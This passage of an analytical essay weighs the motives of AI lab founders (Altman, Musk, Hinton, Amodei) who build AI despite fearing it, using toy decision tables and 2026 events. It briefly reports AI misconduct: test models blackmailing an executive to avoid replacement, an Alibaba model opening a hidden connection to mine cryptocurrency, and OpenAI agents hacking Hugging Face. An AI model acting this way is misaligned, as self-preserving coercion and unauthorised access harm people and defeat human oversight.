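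Other witnesses doubted whether Altman accepted limits on his own power. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said the board dismissed him in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports both accounts and Altman's denial. The testimony is a reason to give his sworn account of his motives less weight than his emails from 2015, though it doesn't settle what he wants.

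The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is not evidence about the founders' motives. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on May 18 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the case ended before jurors could consider whether the founders broke their promises in order to enrich themselves.

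### Safer hands, or just one's own?

Altman warned about the danger of AI before OpenAI existed, which counts against the idea that AI leaders invented the danger to make money. The record instead supports the view that they believe in the danger and accept it partly for money, as Brockman's notes suggest he did.

Money also doesn't explain why the founders fought so bitterly over control. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for *Ego, fear and money*, and concluded that the people most worried about AI justify building it by believing that only they can keep it safe. DeepMind's founders thought this in 2010. Altman and Musk thought they would be safer than DeepMind, and Brockman and Sutskever then decided that OpenAI would be safer without Musk in charge. At most one of these groups could have been the safest choice, so most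 people who hold this belief must be wrong, even if they are sincere.

This belief is hard to tell from ego because ego can produce it. A vain person who rates their own judgment a little too highly and their rival's a little too low can come to see building AGI as a duty, without consciously deciding to risk the world for glory. A commenter on the email archives suspects that Musk would have found some other reason to build AGI himself if he had never quarrelled with Page. The commenter expects people like him to spend surprisingly little time considering whether to join someone else's project and improve it.

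The decision model shows how well that test would work. In the original table, the builder scores their own success at 100 and the rival's at 80. If the 20-point difference is lost glory or profit, an impartial builder would score both at 100. We can then give the builder the option of joining the rival and making its system safer.

| Choice | Score for an ambitious builder | Score for an impartial builder |
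|---|---|---|
| Build alone, at 20% risk | −120 | −120 |
| Join, and cut the rival's risk to 22% | −158 | −142 |
| Join, and cut the rival's risk to 19% | −125 | −109 |
| Join, and cut the rival's risk to 17% | −104 | −87 |

The two builders choose differently only in the third row or, more exactly, when joining would bring the rival's risk to between 18.5% and 20%. Otherwise both join or both build, and an observer can't tell them apart. The test also relies on the builder's own estimate of 20%, which is what vanity distorts most. A builder who sincerely but wrongly put their own risk at 10% would score −10 for building alone and refuse to join in every row.

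Giving up control is a better test, because people can do it whatever they believe about their rivals. DeepMind's founders gave up some control when they sold the company. They wanted a ban on military uses and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered more money but refused these conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. They clearly valued something above money, although the conditions would also have preserved their own influence. Brockman and Sutskever passed a similar test when they offered to make themselves easy to fire.

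Musk did worse. He attended the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board in August 2015, which gave him at least a small chance to influence the leading lab, but within months he had co-founded its competitor, OpenAI. He then left OpenAI when he could not control it either. A sincere fear that Page would let machines destroy humanity might explain why Musk co-founded OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why he left.

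Altman says that nobody should control AGI alone. The hardest test of that position came in November 2023, when the board dismissed him. He was back in five days, and Toner and another director who had voted against him lost their seats. This looks bad for Altman. A more innocent explanation is that many employees threatened to leave with him, and even Sutskever signed a letter supporting his return to try to save the company. But if Altman thought the board's power to remove him was an important safeguard, he could have asked the staff to accept its decision.

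Alexander writes that Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Kokotajlo then started a nonprofit that warns about AI. Neither money nor a wish to run the winning lab explains his decisions very well.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with suitable values that came close to building AGI first. According to a source cited in Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Brockman was assembling a team in August 2026 that he hoped would carry OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses. The heads of safety and ethics left in the same week that OpenAI replaced its chief revenue officer. None of this breaks the promise, which concerned AGI rather than sales. But OpenAI itself would decide whether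 a rival's values were good enough, which is the judgment that ego is most likely to distort.

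## Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton: building because someone else would

Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton have both argued that AI development would go ahead without them. Musk founded a new AI company in 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI and after most of a decade of warning that AI could destroy humanity. Hinton spent about fifty years developing neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and then left Google to warn people about its dangers.

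### Musk changes course

Musk feared that unregulated AI could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to the notes to The Singju Post's transcript of his September 2018 appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast. Tristan Harris has heard that Musk used his only meeting with President Obama to ask for global controls on AI.

In March 2023, Musk called for a pause in AI development while preparing to compete in it. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* describes a Nevada business filing, dated March 9, that lists him as director of X.AI Corporation. Within weeks he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Fortune (2023) quotes the letter's argument that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a group that includes Musk. Pastis (2023) reports that he said of AI at a Tesla event that March, "This one stresses me out."

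Musk's signature on the pause letter is weak evidence of his motives. A pause would have done almost no harm to a company without a product, and would have given it six months to catch up with OpenAI. But someone who sincerely wanted a pause and didn't expect to get one might also have signed the letter and registered the company.

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said he had been "somewhat resistant to making it happen", but that AGI now looked certain to come (quoted in Today in the Markets). Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, reports his other reasons. Musk said he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and he thought a spectator couldn't do much to influence the outcome. He also did not want one company to dominate AI, and he thought the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking".

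Musk left out at least one choice. He was among the richest people in the world and owned Twitter, so he could have campaigned for a halt without building anything. He even told Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on China, that the Chinese government was concerned about the risk and would be open to an international framework, according to NBC San Diego. Musk admitted to having "some vested interest in China", where Tesla has a large factory, so he may have judged its government too generously. But if he believed what he told Gallagher, he had less reason than most people to think a halt impossible. He may have concluded from years of failed warnings that politicians would not act, which is a reasonable guess but much less certain than "AGI is going to happen".

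Musk's other reasons are no stronger. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were already competing in July 2023, so no single company was about to gain a monopoly, and another competitor would make it harder for any of them to slow down. Curiosity is also a weak safeguard, since scientists are very curious about mice and still harm them in experiments.

Musk later sounded less reluctant. PC Gamer describes a post in which he called his past resistance to AI "living in denial" and declared "game on". He was replying to a video of Jensen Huang praising how quickly xAI had set up 100,000 chips. Bartlett, talking to Harris, summed up the post as "I have no choice but to go", though "game on" usually expresses eagerness to compete.

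### "Would I want to be around to see it?"

Harris often cites a remark by Musk as a sign that AI leaders have accepted the end of the world, but he has given two different accounts of where Musk made it. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said Musk made it to Joe Rogan. Five months later, in a conversation with Sam Harris that The Singju Post also transcribed, he thought it was at "the Cannes Film Festival or something".

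The second version is nearly right. Musk made the remark when Mark Read, the head of the advertising company WPP, interviewed him at Cannes Lions, an advertising festival. Love the Work (2024) lists the session for June 19, 2024, in the Lumière Theatre, which the film festival also uses. The mention of Rogan probably comes from a podcast recorded in February 2025. The quotations selected in Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* include Musk's "Only 20 percent chance of annihilation", but not the remark about being around to see it.

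At Cannes, Musk explained how he reconciled himself to a bad outcome. LBBOnline reports that he imagined the worst case, in which "we're going to be annihilated", asked himself whether he would want to be around to see it, and answered "probably yes". MediaPost's *Hail Mary Pass* adds his next words, "Okay, so fatalism." He made a similar remark at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that even if AI turned out badly, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

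Harris describes Musk's remark at Cannes as a death wish, and as a preference for having "my god be the thing that took over". This makes it sound worse than it was, because Musk talked about witnessing the catastrophe, not about causing it or getting the credit. A volcanologist might want to see a huge eruption and still choose to prevent it if possible.

But the remark could do harm, because someone who has reconciled himself to a disaster may do less to prevent it. Musk also seems to think the odds are decent. The Western Journal's *Elon Musk Doubles Down on Free Speech, Offers Ominous Warning* reports that at Cannes he endorsed Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of something terrible, then added that "the glass is 80 percent full". In 2025 he told Rogan that the most likely outcome was "awesome", so he may be taking the gamble partly because he thinks it's a good one.

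Unlike Altman, Musk did not play down the danger as his company grew. In November 2023 he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, only that the chance of AI going bad was "not 0%". He later gave higher figures, though he may just have become more specific.

Musk does not seem to be motivated by a wish to escape death. At Cannes he said he was less interested in investing in longevity, because "it is important that we die at least at some point". He worried that leaders who never died would stop society from changing. He did talk about merging people with AI through brain implants, but mainly so that they could keep up with it.

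### Hinton and the sweetness of discovery

A 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom described Bostrom asking Hinton why he did AI research if he expected governments to misuse it. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He did not claim that other people's actions would have left him no choice, or that his work would make AI safer.

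The word "sweet" came from Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. When people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." The blog post *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* quotes this from a *New York Times* report. By May 2023 Hinton had stopped saying it.

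At the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that when people see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. By then it may be too late to stop. He was partly explaining why he had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In 1949, when the available design was clumsy, he had advised against a crash programme to build one. Two years later other physicists found a much better design, which made the bomb more interesting to build but no less dangerous. He called that design so technically sweet that nobody could argue with it.

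Oppenheimer was excited about the physics before there was any race. The New York Review of Books quotes a letter he wrote after hearing in early 1939 that uranium atoms could split, in which he called the news exciting "in a good honest practical way". The Second World War had not yet started, and the American bomb programme was years away.

Danger can make a subject more attractive. Sam Harris told Tristan Harris that AI risk is fun to think about in a way that other threats aren't. Learning that radioactive waste had made his land uninhabitable for 10,000 years would not be fun, but people enjoy imagining killer robots. This could help explain both the "exciting fire" in the unnamed friend's report and how researchers can discuss extinction over dinner and go back to work the next morning.

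A frightened fatalist would be relieved to learn that superintelligence was impossible, and would welcome an enforceable halt to its development. A researcher driven by curiosity would be disappointed if it were impossible, and might resist a halt.

Two kinds of curiosity have different effects in the decision model. If a builder values seeing a superintelligence at 50 points, no matter who makes it or how it turns out, building scores −70 instead of −120, and leaving it to the rival scores −140 instead of −190. Stopping still scores 0. This curiosity makes stopping less attractive, but building still scores 70 points more than leaving it to the rival, so it adds no new reason to start a lab. A builder who wants to make the discovery personally gets the 50 points only by building, so they have an added reason to race. Hinton's 2015 remark was about making discoveries, while Musk's remark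 at Cannes was about watching, so it doesn't explain well why he founded xAI.

By 2023 Hinton regretted part of his life's work and gave a different reason for having done it. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He used the excuse to feel better about past work, not to justify continuing it. His 2015 answer is probably better evidence of what drove him, because he could have given the same excuse then but chose a less flattering reason.

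For most of Hinton's career, the dangers of AI seemed distant to him. Sam Harris attributes his change of mind to the speed of recent progress, which made those dangers look close. Hinton is therefore a better example of someone who ignored a distant risk to do interesting work than of someone who knowingly accepted a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

### The replaceability argument

Hinton's "normal excuse" is a short form of the replaceability argument, which has five steps:

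1. If I refuse to do this work, someone else will do it.
2. They will do it just as soon and at least as dangerously.
3. My refusal would therefore not reduce the danger.
4. Work that adds no danger is not wrong on account of the danger.
5. So I may do it, and keep the salary or the pleasure of discovery.

The argument is strongest for one engineer among many applicants. In a lab with 1,000 engineers, each might be responsible for 0.1% of its progress. If an applicant is 5% more productive than the next person on the list, turning down the job would slow the lab by 0.005%, or about 80 minutes over a three-year project.

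Even here the fourth step is open to doubt. Someone who steals an unlocked bicycle is still a thief even if the next passer-by would have stolen it. The argument also fails for engineers as a group. Each of the best applicants could truthfully say that their own refusal would hardly matter, but if several hundred of them refused, the lab would have to hire people much further down its list.

Hinton was harder to replace than Musk, because neural networks were unfashionable for decades and few researchers kept working on them. Even so, someone else would probably have done the work eventually. A group in Switzerland was already winning image-recognition contests with neural networks in 2011, a year before Hinton and two students achieved the result that convinced much of the field. But it is doubtful that his work therefore made no difference, because without him the technology might have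 arrived some years later. The delay could have been valuable if safety research needed the time.

The argument that someone else would do it is weakest for the founder of a lab. An engineer fills a vacancy that someone else would have filled, but a founder adds a competitor to labs that carry on, as OpenAI did when Musk founded xAI. The argument is no defence in that case, because the new lab adds to the existing risk. Suppose that four labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their combined risk is about 34%, and a fifth lab with the same chance raises it to about 41%. The real increase might be smaller, since labs use similar methods and might make the same mistakes.

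A leading lab also influences what other labs do. Harris describes the release of ChatGPT as the starting gun for an all-out race. Rivals saw what was possible, and investors saw where to put their money. If OpenAI had waited, Google might have waited longer too, so OpenAI could not assume that its rivals would move at the same speed whatever it did.

Founders also prompt one another to start new labs. Musk's distrust of Google led to OpenAI, and his distrust of OpenAI led to xAI, which he described as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. Both labs were supposed to make a dangerous race safer, but they also added competitors to it.

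### How the belief can make itself true

Two builders who would both prefer to stop may build anyway because each expects the other to. In the decision model's original table, refusing to build is better than building if the chance of a general halt is above about 37%. Suppose the halt would happen if both builders refused. If each gives the other a 30% chance of refusing, both build, and each concludes from the other's building that the pessimism was justified. If each gives the other a 40% chance, neither builds, even though the technology and the builders' wishes are the same.

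Investors strengthen this effect. People who think AGI will come anyway want to own part of it, so they fund the labs. The money pays for chips and researchers, the models improve, and AGI looks even more certain to the next investor. A bank run works in much the same way, because a healthy bank can fail if enough depositors expect it to. Researchers' attitudes may contribute too. In the UCL survey, those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want it developed as fast as possible.

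But some developers would keep building even if they thought a halt was possible, because they think the risk is low or, in a few cases, would accept machines replacing humanity. If frightened developers and investors withdrew, the remaining labs would slow down because they would have less money and fewer skilled staff, but stopping them altogether would probably take laws.

### Technologies that people held back

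Harris's best example of restraint is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Any manufacturer could have argued that its competitors would sell them anyway. After scientists found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, governments agreed to phase them out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Every country eventually joined, and the ozone layer is recovering. When scientists noticed new emissions of a banned CFC in 2018, they traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

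CFCs were much easier to give up than advanced AI would be. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and most consumers hardly noticed the change. Bartlett answered Harris with the example of climate change, which governments have known about for decades but haven't stopped because fossil fuels are so useful. In this respect, AI is much more like fossil fuels than CFCs.

Nuclear weapons are a mixed precedent. Nobody stopped the United States from building them, but the fear that drove the work, that Germany would get the bomb first, turned out to be mistaken. The German army had decided by 1942 that it could not have one in time to affect the war. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project in late 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Many of them had started because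 of competition with Germany, but they continued for other reasons. Some wanted to end the war with Japan, and others wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

Efforts to stop nuclear weapons spreading did better than many people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Harris credits *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, with helping to bring about arms control. The film came out in 1983, so it can't have helped with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But it did depress President Reagan, who signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1987 that abolished a class of missiles.

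Human cloning is the clearest case of a technology that scientists seem able to develop but have not. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, so cloning a person is probably not far beyond current methods. Laws and the fear of professional disgrace discourage it. After another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of gene-edited babies later that year, a Chinese court sent him to prison. His case shows that one determined person can break a taboo, but also that China will punish a scientist who does. But cloning a person would bring little profit and no military advantage, so few people are tempted.

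In some ways, AI is harder to restrain than any of these. It could bring enormous wealth and power, people can copy software in seconds, and experts still disagree about the danger, whereas scientists could measure the ozone hole. Harris also points out that "nuclear weapons don't invent better nuclear weapons". An AI that improves AI could turn a small violation of an agreement into a large lead before anyone noticed.

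In other ways AI should be easier to control. Training the most capable models takes huge data centers full of specialised chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors could find a large data center far more easily than a small laboratory that clones embryos, although working out what its computers are doing would be harder. The precedents disprove the claim that people always build whatever they can. They don't establish how likely a halt in AI development is, but a developer who puts the chance near zero needs a better argument than "technology can't be stopped".

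### China

The most common argument against stopping is that China would carry on. Sam Harris gave a strong version of it to Tristan Harris. He said that if superintelligence arrives suddenly, a country two months ahead might effectively gain control of the world, and democracies can't let an authoritarian state be that country. He acknowledged that this assumes the system obeys whoever builds it.

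Tristan Harris replied, as he had to Bartlett, that neither country would control such a system. He cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari's comparison with the Britons, who hired Saxon mercenaries to fight their northern enemies after the Romans left, only for the Saxons to take over. Harris also asks what America gained from beating China to social media, which he thinks the country never learned to govern.

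Harris is right that an uncontrollable system would not be worth having, but he overstates the case when he calls all current AI uncontrollable. His main evidence is a set of tests in which leading models learned that a fictional company planned to replace them and found compromising information about an executive. By his account, they used blackmail 79% to 96% of the time. He also says that Anthropic trained a later model to blackmail much less often, though models have become better at noticing when they are being tested. Developers now have partial control, and nobody knows how much they would have over a superintelligence.

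The decision model can show how the China argument depends on that uncertainty. In this version, an American builder gives a controlled American system a score of 100 and a controlled Chinese system a score of −100, since China could use it to dominate everyone else. The builder gives a system that escapes control a score of −1,000, whoever built it.

| Risk of losing control | America builds | China builds | Both wait |
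|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +45 | −145 | 0 |
| 20% | −120 | −280 | 0 |
| 50% | −450 | −550 | 0 |
| 100% | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

If both countries face the same risk, America does better to build than to let China build at any risk below 100%. The China argument is therefore a fair objection to America stopping alone, but a poor one to a joint halt, which is better than building at any risk above about 9%. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% would still prefer building to a joint halt, so the argument is most convincing to people who aren't very worried.

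Racing can also make the two countries' risks unequal. If America could win only by rushing, at a 50% risk of catastrophe, racing would score −450. If China would take more care without a rival close behind, and face only a 20% risk, letting China win would score −280. On these numbers, Chinese domination would be better than racing to win, but China might not slow down once it was ahead.

A joint halt would also require China's agreement. Harris thinks the same evidence would frighten both the Chinese and American governments. He gives the example of a model at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened a hidden connection to the outside world during training and began mining cryptocurrency. He argues that a Chinese general who heard about this would be as alarmed as an American one. Gallagher, however, told Musk that China's leaders might not slow down even if they took the warnings to heart,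 and that Xi Jinping would use AI to cement "totalitarian control". A government that values control above everything has reason to want AI it can control, even if it also has reason to fear losing control of the technology.

Gallagher's doubts are a good reason not to rely on a promise from Beijing, but they don't rule out an agreement that each side can check. Reagan did not trust the Soviet Union either, and the missile treaty he signed in 1987 let each country's inspectors visit the other's bases.

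## Anthropic: building the technology in order to make it safer

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Like Musk, they joined a race they feared, but they made a bolder claim than he did, that one more careful builder would reduce the danger, including the danger from everyone else's AI. The replaceability argument is only that one more builder adds no danger.

### The calculated bet

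Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the founders' reasoning. In 2019, several future founders showed that AI systems improve predictably when developers make them larger and train them on more data. They thought AI might match people at most intellectual work within a decade or so. They also believed nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably.

Anthropic's founders could have studied AI safety at a university, but they thought safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. If advanced models are very dangerous, researchers will probably need to study one to prove it.

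Anthropic admitted that this kind of research could speed up a dangerous technology, so it generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable. It trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022, used it mainly for safety research, and began releasing it only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

A forum commenter, kouteiheika, quotes a shorter version of Anthropic's position, which the company calls "a calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to developers who care less about safety. The bet assumes that powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, that a company at the frontier can change how others build it, and that Anthropic can be trusted to be more careful than other developers.

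### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He also called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He therefore sees the technology as inevitable but not the catastrophe. But believing that AI is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling.

The premise that powerful AI would be built regardless was easy to defend in 2021, because OpenAI and DeepMind were already building larger models and would have continued without Anthropic. But this shows only that Anthropic could not have stopped AI development by staying out, since governments might still have stopped it.

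Events in 2026 made a halt look less far-fetched. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. These actions stopped customers from using the models, which is much easier than stopping every company from training new ones, but they showed that a government can act against a frontier lab within days.

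On a Saturday in September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and by that night, Parekh reports, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Agreeing publicly is easy, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea that weekend. Still, the response should have surprised anyone who was sure that no rival would even consider slowing down.

Amodei's case depends only partly on inevitability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling it infeasible is fatalism, but he also considers it undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are enormous, and that people can build AI safely. Someone who holds those views might reject a worldwide halt even if one were possible.

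He also argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, and that with the right choices it can be "very small". This is hard to reconcile with the 25% chance he gave in 2025 of things going really badly, unless he expects people to make some of the wrong choices. In the decision model, building is better than stopping only when the risk is below about 9%, so a developer who thinks the actual risk is 25% can't justify building by citing what the risk would be if everyone made the right choices.

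In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains why he opposed a pause in 2023 but wants to slow down now. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous systems, and that trying to learn from them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair reason to save researchers' time for later, but governments could have used a pause to negotiate an agreement and work out inspections, which take years and don't require a capable model. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with *Core views*, in which Anthropic justified building frontier models that same year by what safety researchers could learn from them.

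### Can a leading lab make the others safer?

Amodei calls his theory of influence the "Race to the Top": Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that makes people want to work there, and competitors copy it so as not to lose them. He says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

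Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised, which would mislead its competitors about what recruits value. Amodei is also the main source for the claim that he has succeeded. Evidence from this autumn is somewhat better. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Amodei says a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. The company may have influenced the accord, although a series of alarming incidents at AI companies could have prompted both the commitment and the accord.

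A leading lab also makes the others go faster. Amodei concedes this, and says that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence. But he adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top works to some extent even for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz picks up on this concession. He thinks Anthropic's idea of the "top" is still woefully inadequate, and that the company gets rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He sees little reason for Anthropic to speed up the race to superintelligence if it could have much of the same influence from second place.

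The example of four labs, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, also shows how much the bet depends on influence. This time, a fifth lab joins to make the others safer. The world is better off only if each rival's risk falls below the level in the last column.

| Fifth lab's own risk | Combined risk if rivals don't change | Each rival's risk must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
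| 0% | 34% | 10% |
| 2% | 36% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 38% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 41% | 7.6% |

Even a perfectly safe fifth lab reduces the risk from the other four only if it changes their behaviour or builds an AI that can defend against theirs, which Amodei thinks is possible. Suppose each of the four has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and the new lab has half that. The new lab must cut each rival's risk by about 12% to keep the overall risk from rising. If its arrival also speeds up the race and raises each rival's risk to 11%, it must cut that risk by about 20%. These numbers are invented, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have published real estimates.

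### Can Anthropic be trusted?

People who start AI labs nearly always think they are the careful ones, so the founders' confidence is weak evidence that they are careful. Amodei has a better record than most. According to Alexander, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2017 that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He was then an ordinary employee at OpenAI, where he later led the faction that wanted more caution and often insisted that the company's work was too dangerous to release.

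His incentives have changed since then. In undated notes on *Core views*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak objects that Anthropic didn't discuss anyone's incentives. He thinks its founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist needs a long defence. He also found no explanation of why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

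A developer can make such a claim believable by promising in advance to stop. In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to publicly commit to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy later that year.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's charge that Anthropic weakened that policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The change follows from Anthropic's own argument. If rivals will carry on regardless and influence comes from being at the front, a company that stops alone loses its influence and gains nothing. But the promise to pause was also a reason to trust Anthropic, and such a promise matters most when competition gives the company a reason to continue. Without it, outsiders have to rely much more on the judgment of the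 people it was supposed to restrain.

### September: one resignation and two confirmations

Jacob Coxon resigned on September 7 after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him warning of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He believed Anthropic's staff knew about this danger but were still racing to develop AI.

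Anthropic's researchers largely agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic's official argument includes only the second reason.

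Hubinger did not resign. According to Tom's Hardware, he offered the reassurance that the company is "trying its best". This is a reason to think well of his colleagues, but it doesn't show that they should be doing this work.

His job suggests a stronger reason to stay. If the risk of extinction is 10% and his team's work removes one hundredth of that risk, the work lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving about eight million lives. Few people could do as much good anywhere else. But his presence could also raise the risk slightly, for example by persuading the public, investors or new recruits that Anthropic has the problem under control, and the same calculation would then count against staying. Whether he should stay depends on which effect is larger, and it is hard for him to judge that impartially.

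Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon resigned. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thinks Anthropic was partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as OpenAI's that summer, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. He criticizes the race more than Anthropic's character. If he is right, a well-meaning frontier company will behave worse than its staff would like.

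The same attack helped change Amodei's mind. In his September essay, published five days after Coxon's resignation, he gives it as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is that AI now does much of the work of building better AI. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two to work on alignment.

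### A call to leave, and a statement

In an open letter published by Transformer on October 8, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. He addressed it to researchers he had trained and others whose work built on his. He wrote that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time.

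Bengio's confession is good evidence about how motivated reasoning works, because he is admitting a fault of his own. But it doesn't fit Anthropic's staff exactly. He avoided conflict between his work and his conscience by believing the danger was far away, whereas Hubinger says it may be less than ten years off. If Hubinger is fooling himself, it is probably about whether his work at Anthropic helps.

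On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement criticising the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In its announcement, the center added that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

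The signatories include Nobel laureates, Tristan Harris, Geoffrey Irving and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for decades. Another is Guillaume Verdon, an accelerationist who wants more intelligence in the universe as soon as possible, so he can hardly think Anthropic is moving too fast. Presumably he objects to its influence over regulation, or to one company gaining so much power. The breadth of the coalition is therefore better evidence that many people distrust Anthropic than that many think it is building too fast.

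Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that the signatories disagree about most things but all fear a company that equates its "own dominance" with everybody's good. He had made a similar charge against utilitarians two months earlier. This worry about the trust premise is reasonable, but the statement does not address the argument that Anthropic's rivals would be worse, which could be true even if Anthropic is unsafe.

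Amodei's essay of November 30 answers several of the charges. He denies that the Race to the Top means trying to win, and says it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes a law that would let the government block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. He also says the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true only some of the time. The company's position has changed since 2022, when it held Claude back rather than push the frontier forward, and it now has a commercial lead.

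### How much time six weeks buys

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted more time to align the model and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

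As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. Anthropic's voluntary wait looks weak by comparison, but it fits the company's view that slowing down alone mostly helps its rivals.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo started after leaving OpenAI, estimated the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. This is presumably because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start training in January with better methods than it had in November and make up most of the lost time.

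| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
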